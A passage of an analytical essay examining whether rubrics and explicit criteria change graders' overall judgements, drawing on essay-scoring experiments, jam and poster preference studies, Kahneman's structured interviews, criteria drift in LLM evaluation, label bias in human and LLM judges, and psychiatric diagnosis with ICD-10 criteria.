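The essays came from a 2005 scoring conference run by the National Writing Project, an American network of writing teachers. Teachers there scored more than 7,500 pieces of student writing. Singer and LeMahieu randomly selected 257 of these from grades 6 to 8, sampling within each performance level to cover the full range. Graders used a six-point scale for the overall score and for each of six traits: ideas, organisation, voice, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). The overall score was supposed to be a separate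 judgement, not an average of the traits.

Thirty-four teachers trained together for about six hours, with the same rubrics and sample essays. The researchers then randomly assigned six of them to score the traits before the whole essay and the other 28 to give the overall score first. Three months later, in a different place, five other teachers gave the same essays only an overall score, and eight more scored only the traits. These 13 had similar training from the same trainers but learned only the rubric they would use. In every condition, two graders scored each essay, and a third stepped in if they differed by more than a point.

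| Average score | Traits first, then overall | Overall first, then traits | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Word choice | 3.06 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Average of the six traits | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |

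Graders who scored the traits first gave overall scores about a fifth of a point higher than other graders did. The F statistic, which is around 1 when the conditions make no difference, was 18.31. Every trait followed the same pattern except conventions, where F was 0.40.

Singer and LeMahieu think that graders who score an essay trait by trait find more to reward. They borrow the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing", which means searching only until one has enough information for an acceptable decision. On this account, a teacher looks for evidence that the essay has reached a certain level and awards that level once she finds it. If she scores six traits, she searches six times instead of once, so she has more chances to find something good. The conventions trait would be the exception because graders score it mostly by spotting errors, which leaves little room for generosity.

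Eight randomly chosen graders also described their thoughts aloud as they scored. One who scored the traits first said she felt she had been too hard on the papers and had told herself, "If you're leaning more toward the higher end, go with it." Graders seemed especially willing to round up when they were undecided between two scores. When they reached the overall score, they gave it very quickly. One transcript has two single-spaced pages on the traits and one sentence on the essay as a whole.

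That speed makes the overall score hard to interpret. A grader who has just given an essay mostly threes may give it a three overall without considering the essay again, and that score would be closer to compliance than to a changed opinion. The pressure to be consistent also worked in the other direction. One grader who gave the overall score first said that it made her second-guess her trait scores, and that she had to remind herself the two did not have to match.

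### Knowing the criteria and applying them

The 34 graders who trained together all knew the same criteria and differed only in when they applied them. Those who gave the overall score first averaged 2.77, almost the same as the 2.79 from graders who never scored the traits. This suggests that knowing the criteria doesn't change a grader's overall judgement unless she applies them first. If so, giving graders a rubric to read would not be enough to change their overall scores.

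The first half of this inference is shaky because every grader in the experiment had written criteria. The graders who gave only overall scores trained with a written rubric for that score and sample essays for each score level. The comparison therefore shows at most that learning the detailed trait rubric added little beyond the overall rubric and sample essays.

The second half is better supported because the researchers gave all the graders the same training and then randomly assigned them to the two orders. But all the traits-first scores came from six people, who may simply have been more generous than the other graders.

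The statistical test does not rule this out. It treats each of the 257 essays as a separate observation, so it tests whether the same graders would probably give higher scores to other essays like these. A school choosing a scoring order needs to know whether other graders would also score higher if they started with the traits, and for that question one side of the comparison has only six observations.

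Suppose the graders shared the work evenly and their average scores would have varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points even if they had all read the same essays in the same order. The standard error of the difference between six graders and 28 is then

0.3 × √(1/6 + 1/28) ≈ 0.13

and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.23 or more, in one direction or the other, about 9 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would do so about 31 per cent of the time. Singer and LeMahieu report a probability below 0.05 per cent. Their graders agreed on 95 per cent of scores, which might seem to leave little room for personal generosity, but they counted scores one point apart as agreement.

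The scores from graders who rated only the traits are a bigger problem for the satisficing explanation. These graders also searched for merit trait by trait, with no earlier overall score to limit them, so they should have been as generous as the traits-first group. But their trait scores averaged 2.81, compared with 3.11 for the traits-first group. This gap arose before the traits-first group gave an overall score, while both groups were doing the same task.

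The simplest explanation is that the six graders were lenient. This would also explain the result for conventions, since counting spelling mistakes leaves less room for leniency. Alternatively, knowing that an overall score would follow may have made the traits-first graders more generous, though it is hard to see why. Or the later session may have been stricter in general, but then its overall-only scores would also be too low, and their close match with the 2.77 would be a coincidence.

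Leniency could also explain the size of the shift. The traits-first graders' overall scores were 0.23 higher than the overall-first graders', and their trait averages were 0.25 higher. If those six graders were about a quarter of a point more generous about everything, that would account for the difference without any effect of scoring order. The experiment could have controlled for this by having every grader use both orders on different essays, so that each person's generosity cancelled out.

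Singer and LeMahieu also compare only average scores, not how the essays ranked under each scoring order. Even if scoring order had a real effect, it might only have made graders stricter or more lenient, as with the shared pass mark.

They recommend giving the overall score first when graders have to provide both, because that score then stays closest to one given alone. This makes sense for anyone who wants an overall score uninfluenced by the criteria. It does not mean that the lower score is more accurate, since the essays had no correct score to compare it with.

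Whether any real effect raises or lowers scores probably also depends on what the criteria ask graders to look for. Singer and LeMahieu point out that looking for shortcomings could produce a different score from looking for accomplishments. Error Span Annotation, in which translation graders mark errors before they score, might therefore lower scores even if a list of merits raises them.

### Reasons for liking jam

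Psychologists who study decisions have done more to test whether breaking a judgement into parts changes it. In a well-known experiment from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each. Trained experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th in a larger set. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

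According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the control group's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had given reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people often don't know why they like something. When asked, they mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, even if it had little to do with their first reaction. They then adopt the opinion that their reasons imply.

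A second experiment, with 243 students choosing psychology courses, included a condition much closer to using a rubric. One group only read descriptions of nine courses. Another wrote down reasons for and against taking each course. A third rated, for each piece of information in turn, whether it made them more or less likely to take the course. The expert standard was the opinion of students who had already taken the courses. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that matched this standard less well, and AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much* reports that rating every piece of information did more harm than giving reasons.

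Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes makes people distinguish less sharply between their options, perhaps because they begin to give the attributes similar weight. Suppose a grader normally gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and four lesser qualities 0.1 each. An accurate answer with two of the lesser qualities scores 0.8, and an inaccurate one with three of them scores 0.3. If going through the list leads her to weight all five equally, both answers score 0.6 and she no longer has a preference.

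Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that the expert standard is open to question, since someone who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. They therefore ran an experiment in which people could later judge their own choices. Forty-three female students looked at five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly allowed to choose one to take home.

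Students who had not analysed their reasons rated the paintings 3.2 points higher than the humorous posters on a nine-point scale, while those who had analysed them rated the paintings 0.6 points higher. Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 20 of 21 (95 per cent) took a painting home, compared with 14 of the 22 (64 per cent) who had.

This is better evidence that judgements changed than anything in the grading experiments, because the students had little reason to stick to what they had written. The experimenter threw the sheet of reasons into a bin before they rated the posters. She left the room while they chose, and the posters were rolled up so she could not see which one they took. A student who took the cat poster presumably wanted it at the time.

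The change did not seem to last. When another experimenter telephoned an average of 25 days later, students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group. Wilson and colleagues think that people return to their usual way of judging and later regret what they chose under a temporary one. This can't fully explain the result, because even students who had analysed their reasons and still chosen a painting were somewhat less satisfied than control students who had chosen one. But if rubrics work the same way, a grader might sincerely prefer one answer while she has the criteria in mind and another a few weeks later.

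### How well the jam result holds up

A limited search found no direct replication of the jam experiment by an independent team. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who turned it into a teaching demonstration at New York University, report average correlations of nearly 0.60 when participants gave no reasons and under 0.20 when they did. They don't give the number of participants, and the figures may not come from a new sample.

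The MIT Press Reader raises two doubts about what the original jam experiment shows. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so some may have been trying to look consistent. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions, so they were working from memory. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five students are too few to show much. Graders usually have the output in front of them as they fill in a rubric, so if memory was the problem, rubrics should distort judgements less than the jam experiment suggests.

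In the 2000s the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues went further than Wilson and Schooler, arguing that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after thinking hard. In one of their experiments participants read about four cars with ten attributes each. After a period of distraction 60 per cent chose the best car, compared with 25 per cent of those who had spent the time deliberating. Many researchers could not reproduce this result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether they had deliberated, solved puzzles or answered at once. This is a good reason not to treat Wilson and Schooler's jam result as a general rule that thinking makes judgements worse, though it does not refute their narrower claim about analysing reasons.

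### Kahneman's advice to score the parts first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended analysing the parts first, partly because of an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. By his account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit from a conversation on a range of topics, and these impressions were almost useless for predicting how recruits would do as soldiers. Kahneman told the interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

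The sum of the six scores predicted commanders' later evaluations much better than the old impressions did, and the intuitive score at the end did about as well as the sum. But Kahneman had changed the questions as well as the order, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from delaying the overall judgement. To find out, he would have needed a second group of interviewers who asked the same factual questions but gave their overall score before the trait scores. It is also unclear whether the closing score was a fresh judgement or mostly a summary of the six scores the interviewer had just written.

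In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a similar procedure for business decisions such as acquisitions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). They call the scores on separate attributes "mediating assessments" because they come between the evidence and the final decision. Decision-makers settle in advance which attributes to score and how, stick to facts as far as they can, and reach an overall evaluation only when all the scores are complete. In an interview published in the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that one of the procedure's essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

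*Making better decisions every time*, a Sydney Business Insights article, describes three authors' proposal to extend the method of structured interviews from hiring to strategy. In a structured interview, the interviewer rates key traits before making a final evaluation. The three authors think this approach would also improve strategic decisions, which is plausible, but they have not tested it. An analogy with hiring is not enough to support the article's title.

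### Why one warns against analysis and the other recommends it

In both lines of research, going through the parts first changes the overall judgement. The findings differ on whether this improves the judgement, which depends largely on how good the first impression was.

A student's first reaction to a jam or a poster is a good guide to whether she will like it, so analysis can make her choice worse. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* attributes the poster result to people relying less on their immediate feeling when they deliberate, which hurts when that feeling is a sound basis for the choice. Interviewers' first impressions of recruits were a poor guide to how they would perform as soldiers, so Kahneman risked little by having interviewers delay their overall judgement.

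The criteria also differed. The students who tasted jam had to think of their own reasons on the spot, while Kahneman chose traits that he expected to matter in combat. But giving people a list is evidently not enough, because the students who rated every piece of information about the courses used attributes supplied by the researchers, and they apparently did worst of all. The list also has to focus on what matters and convey a sensible idea of how much each item counts, which a long description of a course does not do.

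People who know a subject well may also be less likely to change their attitudes when they analyse their reasons. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while those who knew a lot did not. Experienced graders might change their minds less than crowd workers when they apply a rubric, because the reasons they think of are more likely to be the ones behind their first judgement.

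Judging some parts of an answer to the tenant with the missing deposit is like judging the jam, and judging other parts is like judging the recruit. A grader can probably tell at once whether the tone would put her off, and six questions about tone might only confuse her. But she can't tell from a general impression whether the deadline for a claim is correct.

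## What graders do when they apply a rubric

A grader's scores don't show how she used the criteria to reach them. She might go through the rubric and base her judgement on the points, or she might react to the output first and then look for the description that best fits her reaction. Researchers study this by asking graders to think aloud as they work, interviewing them afterwards, or logging the changes they make to the criteria.

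The first two methods rely on what graders say about their own thinking, and they may reconstruct some of it afterwards, as the students did with their reasons for liking a jam. Suppose a grader reads the tenancy answer and says, "There's no deadline, so I'll give it a six." The missing deadline may have lowered her score. Or she may have found the answer rather thin, settled on a six, and then picked the deadline to justify it. The transcript would be the same either way. If she names the score first and looks at the criteria later, that is better evidence of relabelling, although she may have silently considered the deadline before she spoke.

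Thinking aloud can also change how people grade. A grader who has to keep talking may consult the rubric more than usual because it gives her something to say. A log of edits avoids this problem, but it records only what she changed and when, not why.

### Essay raters between an impression and a scale

The best-known study of this kind is *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* (2002), in which the language-testing researcher Tom Lumley asked what the criteria mean to the people who use them. According to the summary of Lumley's *Assessing second language writing*, four experienced raters thought aloud as they scored 24 texts by adults learning English. Lumley analysed the order in which they did things, how they interpreted the scoring categories and what they found difficult. The raters struggled to reconcile the wording of the scale with a complex, intuitive impression they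 had formed at the start.

This struggle is hard to explain if the raters were only relabelling, because a rater who fits every criterion score to her first impression has nothing to reconcile unless the wording is too specific to fit. The raters weren't just applying rules either, because then their impressions would not have got in the way. But the struggle doesn't show that the scale changed their minds. A rater who complies with the scale by writing down a 4 when she thinks the text deserves a 5 would feel the same tension.

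Lumley concluded that raters need training to score reliably. Training can teach them what to do when their impression of a text conflicts with the scale, for example to follow the scale whenever the text is too short. They would then agree more often, even if their private opinions of the text differed.

Without such conventions, graders who share a scale can still disagree a lot. Erdosy (2001) points out that raters of second-language essays vary even when told to use the scale's descriptions. He quotes an earlier researcher, Vaughan, as saying that raters don't "internalize a predetermined grid that they apply uniformly to every essay". This is evidence that raters don't follow rules mechanically, but it doesn't show relabelling, since two raters can honestly read the same description differently.

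### Lecturers who turn to the criteria afterwards

More direct evidence of relabelling comes from British universities. For their 2011 article *Mark my words*, Sue Bloxham, Pete Boyd and Susan Orr had 12 lecturers think aloud while grading students' written work. Many did not use the written criteria as they marked. Those who did mostly turned to them after reaching a grade, to refine, check or justify it.

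Refining, checking and justifying a grade are different, though. Suppose a lecturer has 62 in mind for an essay. If she reads the criteria, notices that the essay never discusses opposing evidence and lowers the grade to 58, the criteria have affected the grade. If she only looks for phrases that will explain a 62 to the student, she is relabelling. Graders who consult the criteria late could be doing either, and to tell which, one would need to know how often their grades changed.

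The lecturers may also have known the criteria so well that they no longer needed to look at them. Someone who has marked hundreds of essays for the quality of their argument will probably notice a weak argument without checking the rubric. Criteria she learned years earlier could then shape her first impression of an essay, even though she seems to ignore them.

Research on consistent graders supports a larger role for the rubric. In his work on essay scorers in the late 1990s, including a 1997 article on their reading styles, Edward Wolfe linked consistent scoring with close attention to the features the rubric names. If so, relabelling may be partly a habit of less consistent graders. But scorers in large testing programmes usually learn to talk about essays in the rubric's terms, and those who learn this best may also be best at learning to give the expected scores. They would then closely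 follow the rubric when explaining their verdicts, whether or not they had used it to reach them.

### Why a list of criteria may not settle the grade

In a 2009 article on the "indeterminacy" of preset criteria, D. Royce Sadler, who studies assessment in higher education, argued that any list of criteria includes only some of the many things that can make a piece of work good or bad. Graders who try to follow a rubric might therefore still depart from it, because the main strength or weakness of a piece of work may not be on the list. A grader then has to ignore that quality, count it under a criterion where it doesn't belong, or openly depart from the rubric.

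The tenancy rubric has this problem. Suppose an answer meets all five criteria and earns all ten points, but also advises the tenant to stop paying rent on her new flat until the old landlord returns the deposit, which could get her evicted. No criterion covers harmful advice. If a grader takes two points off for "workable order" instead, her total is closer to what the answer deserves, but she has misreported the order of the steps. Adding a criterion for harmful advice would address this fault but not other unforeseen ones.

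Sadler's argument is about what lists of criteria can do, so it doesn't depend on a sample of graders. It doesn't apply if an organisation defines the grade as the rubric total, because the criteria then determine the grade, though that grade may no longer match anyone's view of the work. The argument is also weaker for narrow tasks, such as writing exactly ten one-sentence reviews, where a short list can cover most of what matters.

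The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study recovered the intended order of answers better by comparing them than by using rubrics. This might be because experienced evaluators recognise tacit qualities that they find difficult to list in advance, an idea for which Yang and colleagues cite both Sadler and Bloxham's group. But if tacit expertise were the main reason, the most senior lawyers should have gained the most from comparing, and they gained the least. Yang and colleagues note that less experienced lawyers also benefited, despite having less tacit knowledge. This fits a simpler explanation, that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. The most senior group was small, so the evidence is not conclusive.

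### Criteria drift

These studies keep the criteria fixed and examine how graders use them. But people who evaluate AI outputs often write their own criteria, and can change them when an output doesn't fit. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift".

The participants were nine people who built products with language models and had volunteered through Twitter. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each output, and looks for automatic checks that match those ratings. Most worked on 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people, places or organisations from tweets and described each in a sentence. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud throughout.

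Drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first rejected any output unless every name the model picked out was a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

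Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant, unsure whether the model could mention a company that appeared only in a hashtag, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Here the outputs influence the criteria, but this is not necessarily relabelling. Suppose a grader requires every tenancy answer to state the deadline for a claim. She then reads an answer that explains that the deadline varies by region and links to an official page that lists the deadline for each region. She likes it, and changes the criterion to "states the deadline or shows where to find it". If the link is as useful to the tenant as the date, she has learned something about what she wants from an answer. But she may have changed the criterion only because the answer was charming,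 in which case she has fitted the criterion to her verdict, and the log of her edits would look the same.

Several participants also went back and changed earlier grades, so their overall verdicts weren't fixed either. One mentioned twice that they had given an output a bad grade, without believing it was bad, to be consistent with previous grades. This is a rare direct report of compliance, and it shows that graders' own earlier verdicts can put pressure on them even when nobody is checking their work.

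Drift makes scores harder to compare. If a grader relaxes a criterion after 40 of 100 outputs, one of the first 40 can fail when it would have passed later. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess outputs after they update their criteria, as teachers do when they revise a rubric partway through a pile of assignments. They doubt that the criteria would settle permanently with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model produces new kinds of output.

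### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had got help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice on diet and Crohn's disease. For each request, participants wrote criteria for a good answer, read three AI answers, then revised their criteria or added new ones.

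The experts first drew on their professional knowledge. One dietitian, for example, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar. The experts paid more attention to presentation after seeing the AI's answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about ease of understanding before they saw the answers, but wrote or revised an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

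Some of the new criteria corrected faults. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Others seem to have come from features that people happened to see and like. After reading an answer that began by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, one dietitian added that answers should do this "right away". Experts, lay people and language models wrote more similar criteria at this stage, apparently because they had all read the same answers.

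Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether drift is partly overfitting, in which criteria fit the outputs they were written from too closely and work less well for others. A dietitian who has read three tidy answers with bullet points may add a criterion for bullet points, and later penalise a clear answer in prose. Nobody in the study wrote a second set of criteria without seeing outputs, so some additions may just reflect another chance to think. Participants also gave no overall grades, so the study can't show whether the new criteria would have changed them.

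An experiment with LLM judges gives some idea of whether looking at outputs before writing criteria makes the criteria more useful. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), Shen, Qiu and colleagues had two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, write rubrics and use them to choose the better of two responses. The table shows how often each model chose correctly on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

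| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |

Rubrics written after seeing sample responses were 9 to 24 points more accurate than those written from the question alone, so adapting criteria to outputs helped these models on balance. In three of the four comparisons, though, the judge did slightly better with no rubric. Yang and colleagues cite this work when discussing tacit expertise, but it tested only language models, so it can't show what human experts find hard to put into words.

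Shen and colleagues then improved the rubrics with a procedure that splits any criterion met by more than two of eight sample responses into narrower ones, and discards criteria that rate a weaker model's outputs above a stronger model's. The best version raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.3 per cent on JudgeBench and 73.7 per cent on PPE. Discarding criteria resembles relabelling, because the researchers keep only those consistent with their existing verdict that the stronger model's answers are better. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict such verdicts. But a rubric built this way would be poor evidence that the stronger model really is better, since the researchers removed the criteria that favoured the weaker one.

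### The same text with a different author

If graders fit their reasons to a verdict, something that changes the verdict should also change how they apply their criteria. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* with labels that named a human or an AI as the author. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Evaluators chose which version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels. The table shows how often they chose the AI's version.

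| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People were 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose the AI's version when they thought a human had written it, and the models were 34.3 points more likely. The text was the same, so the label must have caused the difference.

The analysis of changing criteria, however, covers only language models. The human participants gave no reasons for their choices, so nobody knows whether the labels changed their criteria. In a second study, 14 models briefly explained each choice. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of these explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with reversed ones. The models changed their choice in 32.5 per cent of the pairs, and they often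 reversed how they applied a criterion too. One model praised Queneau's invented alien words when the passage was labelled as his, but called them excessive when it was labelled as AI-written.

Three LLM coders sorted the reasons into six criteria. When a model mentioned a formal constraint, such as a rule about letters, in its explanations both before and after the labels changed, the constraint favoured a different passage the second time in 30.1 per cent of cases. The figure for the clarity criterion was 9 per cent. At least one criterion favoured a different passage in 96 per cent of the pairs where the model's choice changed, compared with about 1 per cent of the pairs where the choice stayed the same.

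This looks like large-scale relabelling, but the models wrote their explanations after choosing. A model that has to justify choosing a different passage will naturally find something to say in its favour, and Haverals and Martin say they expected the close match for this reason. The label may also have affected how the models read each passage before they chose, but we can't tell from the explanations whether the changed reading or the choice came first.

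One exercise required a passage without the letter "e", a rule people can easily check. Barbara Wright's translation of Queneau's passage follows the rule, but GPT-4's passage breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's passage 11 times out of 38 when it was labelled as AI-written and 23 times out of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. Among people, the share fell from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These numbers are small, but they fit the expectation that an overall impression has less influence on how graders judge criteria that are easy to check. Language models are known to be bad at tracking individual letters, so this rule was not easy for them to check, and one model praised GPT-4's passage for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative".

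### How often relabelling happens

Some graders use criteria to justify a grade they have already reached, as some of the British lecturers did, but none of these studies shows how common this is. Five of the nine people who used EvalGen had criteria that drifted. If the nine had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of drift anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent. They were volunteers, so even this range may be too narrow.

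A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the share of graders who ever relabel a verdict, but would not show what share of verdicts they relabel. A lecturer might use the criteria to justify her first impression of most essays, but change her mind about the few where applying them makes her notice something important. If asked how she marks, she would probably describe the usual case. To find the exceptions, researchers would have to record her verdict on each essay before and after she applied the criteria.

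## Psychiatrists' diagnoses before and after applying written criteria

Researchers in psychiatry have collected before-and-after judgements, which are missing for essay graders. At a university clinic in Rio de Janeiro, trainee psychiatrists diagnosed patients in their usual way and later checked the same patients against the official criteria. The researchers concluded that the criteria did not change the trainees' opinions, but the study's figures don't support this.

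### Why psychiatry wrote its criteria down

The American Psychiatric Association published the first two editions of its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM) in 1952 and 1968. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, both gave only a short description of each disorder, and clinicians judged how closely a patient resembled it. They found this easy, but studies from the 1960s showed that it made their diagnoses less reliable. A joint American and British project then found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones did.

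A group at Washington University in St. Louis, led by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, wanted to replace these descriptions with operational criteria, which are explicit conditions with a rule for how many a patient must meet. The group published its criteria in 1972, according to *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual*. DSM-III, the third edition of the manual, adopted the approach in 1980. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that the edition's designers concentrated on getting psychiatrists to agree and hoped that evidence that the diagnoses were valid would follow. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 uses similar criteria. For example, a mild depressive episode requires at least two of three core symptoms (low mood, loss of interest and tiredness) and at least two from a longer list, normally for two weeks or more.

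It is not clear that agreement improved permanently. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists kappas for schizophrenia of 0.57 in a 1974 review, 0.81 in the DSM-III field trials and 0.46 in the field trials for DSM-5, published in 2013. In the paper's own study, 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written cases, and two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55 per cent of the time.

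But Boberg and colleagues did not tell the doctors to apply the criteria systematically, so the result may reflect how doctors usually diagnose more than the effect of the criteria. In one case that met the criteria for schizophrenia, 41 per cent of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 37 per cent diagnosed schizophrenia. The researchers suggest that doctors often focused on a striking feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms. This would be expected if doctors compared patients with a prototype instead of working through the manual.

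### Seventeen residents and 85 patients

In *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians' opinion on the diagnosis*, Rocha Neto, Lessa and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when psychiatry residents at a Rio clinic work through the diagnostic manual. The residents learn the ICD-10 criteria in their first year, but in daily practice they record the code for the disorder that the patient seems to match, without checking each criterion.

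The data came from an exercise in a 2022 course on avoiding diagnostic bias. Thirteen residents from the course and four from the research team took part. Each resident re-diagnosed the last five patients they had seen, using the ICD-10 criteria as a checklist and considering alternative diagnoses, then compared the result with their original diagnosis. The researchers counted one diagnosis per patient and sorted the diagnoses into broad groups, such as depressive disorders and personality disorders.

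After the residents applied the criteria, 25 of the 85 patients (29.4 per cent) had a diagnosis from a different group. This count excludes changes within a group, such as from moderate to severe depression. The table shows how patients moved between groups, except for one patient with an alcohol-related disorder, whose diagnosis did not change.

| Diagnostic group | Before | Stayed | Moved out | Moved in | After |
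|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety-related | 14 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| Bipolar | 13 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Depressive | 12 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Neurodevelopmental | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Personality | 23 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Schizophrenia spectrum | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 21 |

Residents changed seven of the 12 depression diagnoses but one of the 20 schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses. Rocha Neto and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often diagnoses changed (p = 0.07), but with so few patients in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

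A patient whose diagnosis changes from depression to an anxiety disorder may well keep the same antidepressant, but one whose diagnosis changes from depression to bipolar disorder, as happened to three patients, usually needs different drugs. The researchers therefore called all changes "critical" except those among depression, anxiety and personality disorders. They report critical changes in 20.2 per cent of all evaluations, but their table contains only 14 that fit their definition, or about 17 per cent. On either figure, at least one patient in six had a change of diagnosis that could affect treatment.

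Yet Rocha Neto and colleagues conclude that applying the criteria did not significantly change the residents' opinions (Stuart–Maxwell test, χ² = 5.25, p = 0.39).

### A test of totals

The Stuart–Maxwell test compares the number of patients with each diagnosis before and after. It does not ask how many patients' diagnoses changed. With only two diagnoses it becomes McNemar's test, for which Penn State's *Advanced Topics I* gives a formula equivalent to

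χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of patients who moved from the first diagnosis to the second, and c the number who moved the other way.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with depression and 100 with an anxiety disorder. After checking the criteria, the doctors move 30 patients from depression to anxiety and 30 from anxiety to depression. There are still 100 patients with each diagnosis, but 60 of the 200 have a new one. The test value is (30 − 30)² / 60 = 0, the lowest possible value, so the test gives no evidence of a shift. If the doctors had moved just ten patients from depression to anxiety and none back, the value would have been 10, with a p-value of about 0.002. That would be strong evidence of a shift, even though far fewer diagnoses had changed.

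Hanson's university lecture notes, *Analysis of matched pairs*, illustrate the difference with a survey that asked 1,600 British voters twice, six months apart, whether they approved of the prime minister. Approval fell from 59 to 55 per cent, but 150 people stopped approving and 86 started, so nearly 15 per cent changed their answer.

The test is useful for other questions, such as whether two doctors reading the same X-rays diagnose a disease equally often. The equivalent for rubrics is comparing the average score with and without one, which misses changes that cancel out. Stable diagnoses affect the test so little that users of the software have to leave out any category with perfect agreement, according to R Documentation's *StuartMaxwellTest*. That is probably why the researchers dropped the patient with the alcohol-related disorder.

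Most of the residents' changes cancelled out. Depression lost seven patients and gained four, so its total fell only from 12 to 9. Across all six groups, 25 patients changed diagnosis, but seven changes would have been enough to produce the new totals. Rocha Neto and colleagues report that their test had a power of 0.94, or a 94 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect, but they warn that power calculated after the fact can be too high. Even if the figure is right, it applies only to detecting a shift in the totals.

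Kappa is a better guide to individual change. The researchers do not report it for this study, but anyone can calculate it from their table. The residents kept 59 of 84 diagnoses, so the observed agreement is 0.702. The agreement expected by chance, given the totals before and after, is 0.197. Kappa is therefore

(0.702 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) ≈ 0.63

This is well short of the near-perfect agreement that the paper's title suggests.

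The residents plainly changed some diagnoses, so the useful test is whether they changed more than they would have without the criteria.

### An earlier study at the same clinic

*Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* (Rocha Neto, Sinem and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study with fewer residents but more patients than the 2024 study. The researchers invited 30 residents, and three agreed to take part, all of them women. After a routine appointment, the resident reviewed the patient's file and checked the recorded diagnosis against the ICD-10 criteria, including those that would rule it out. The three residents reviewed 146 patients in total.

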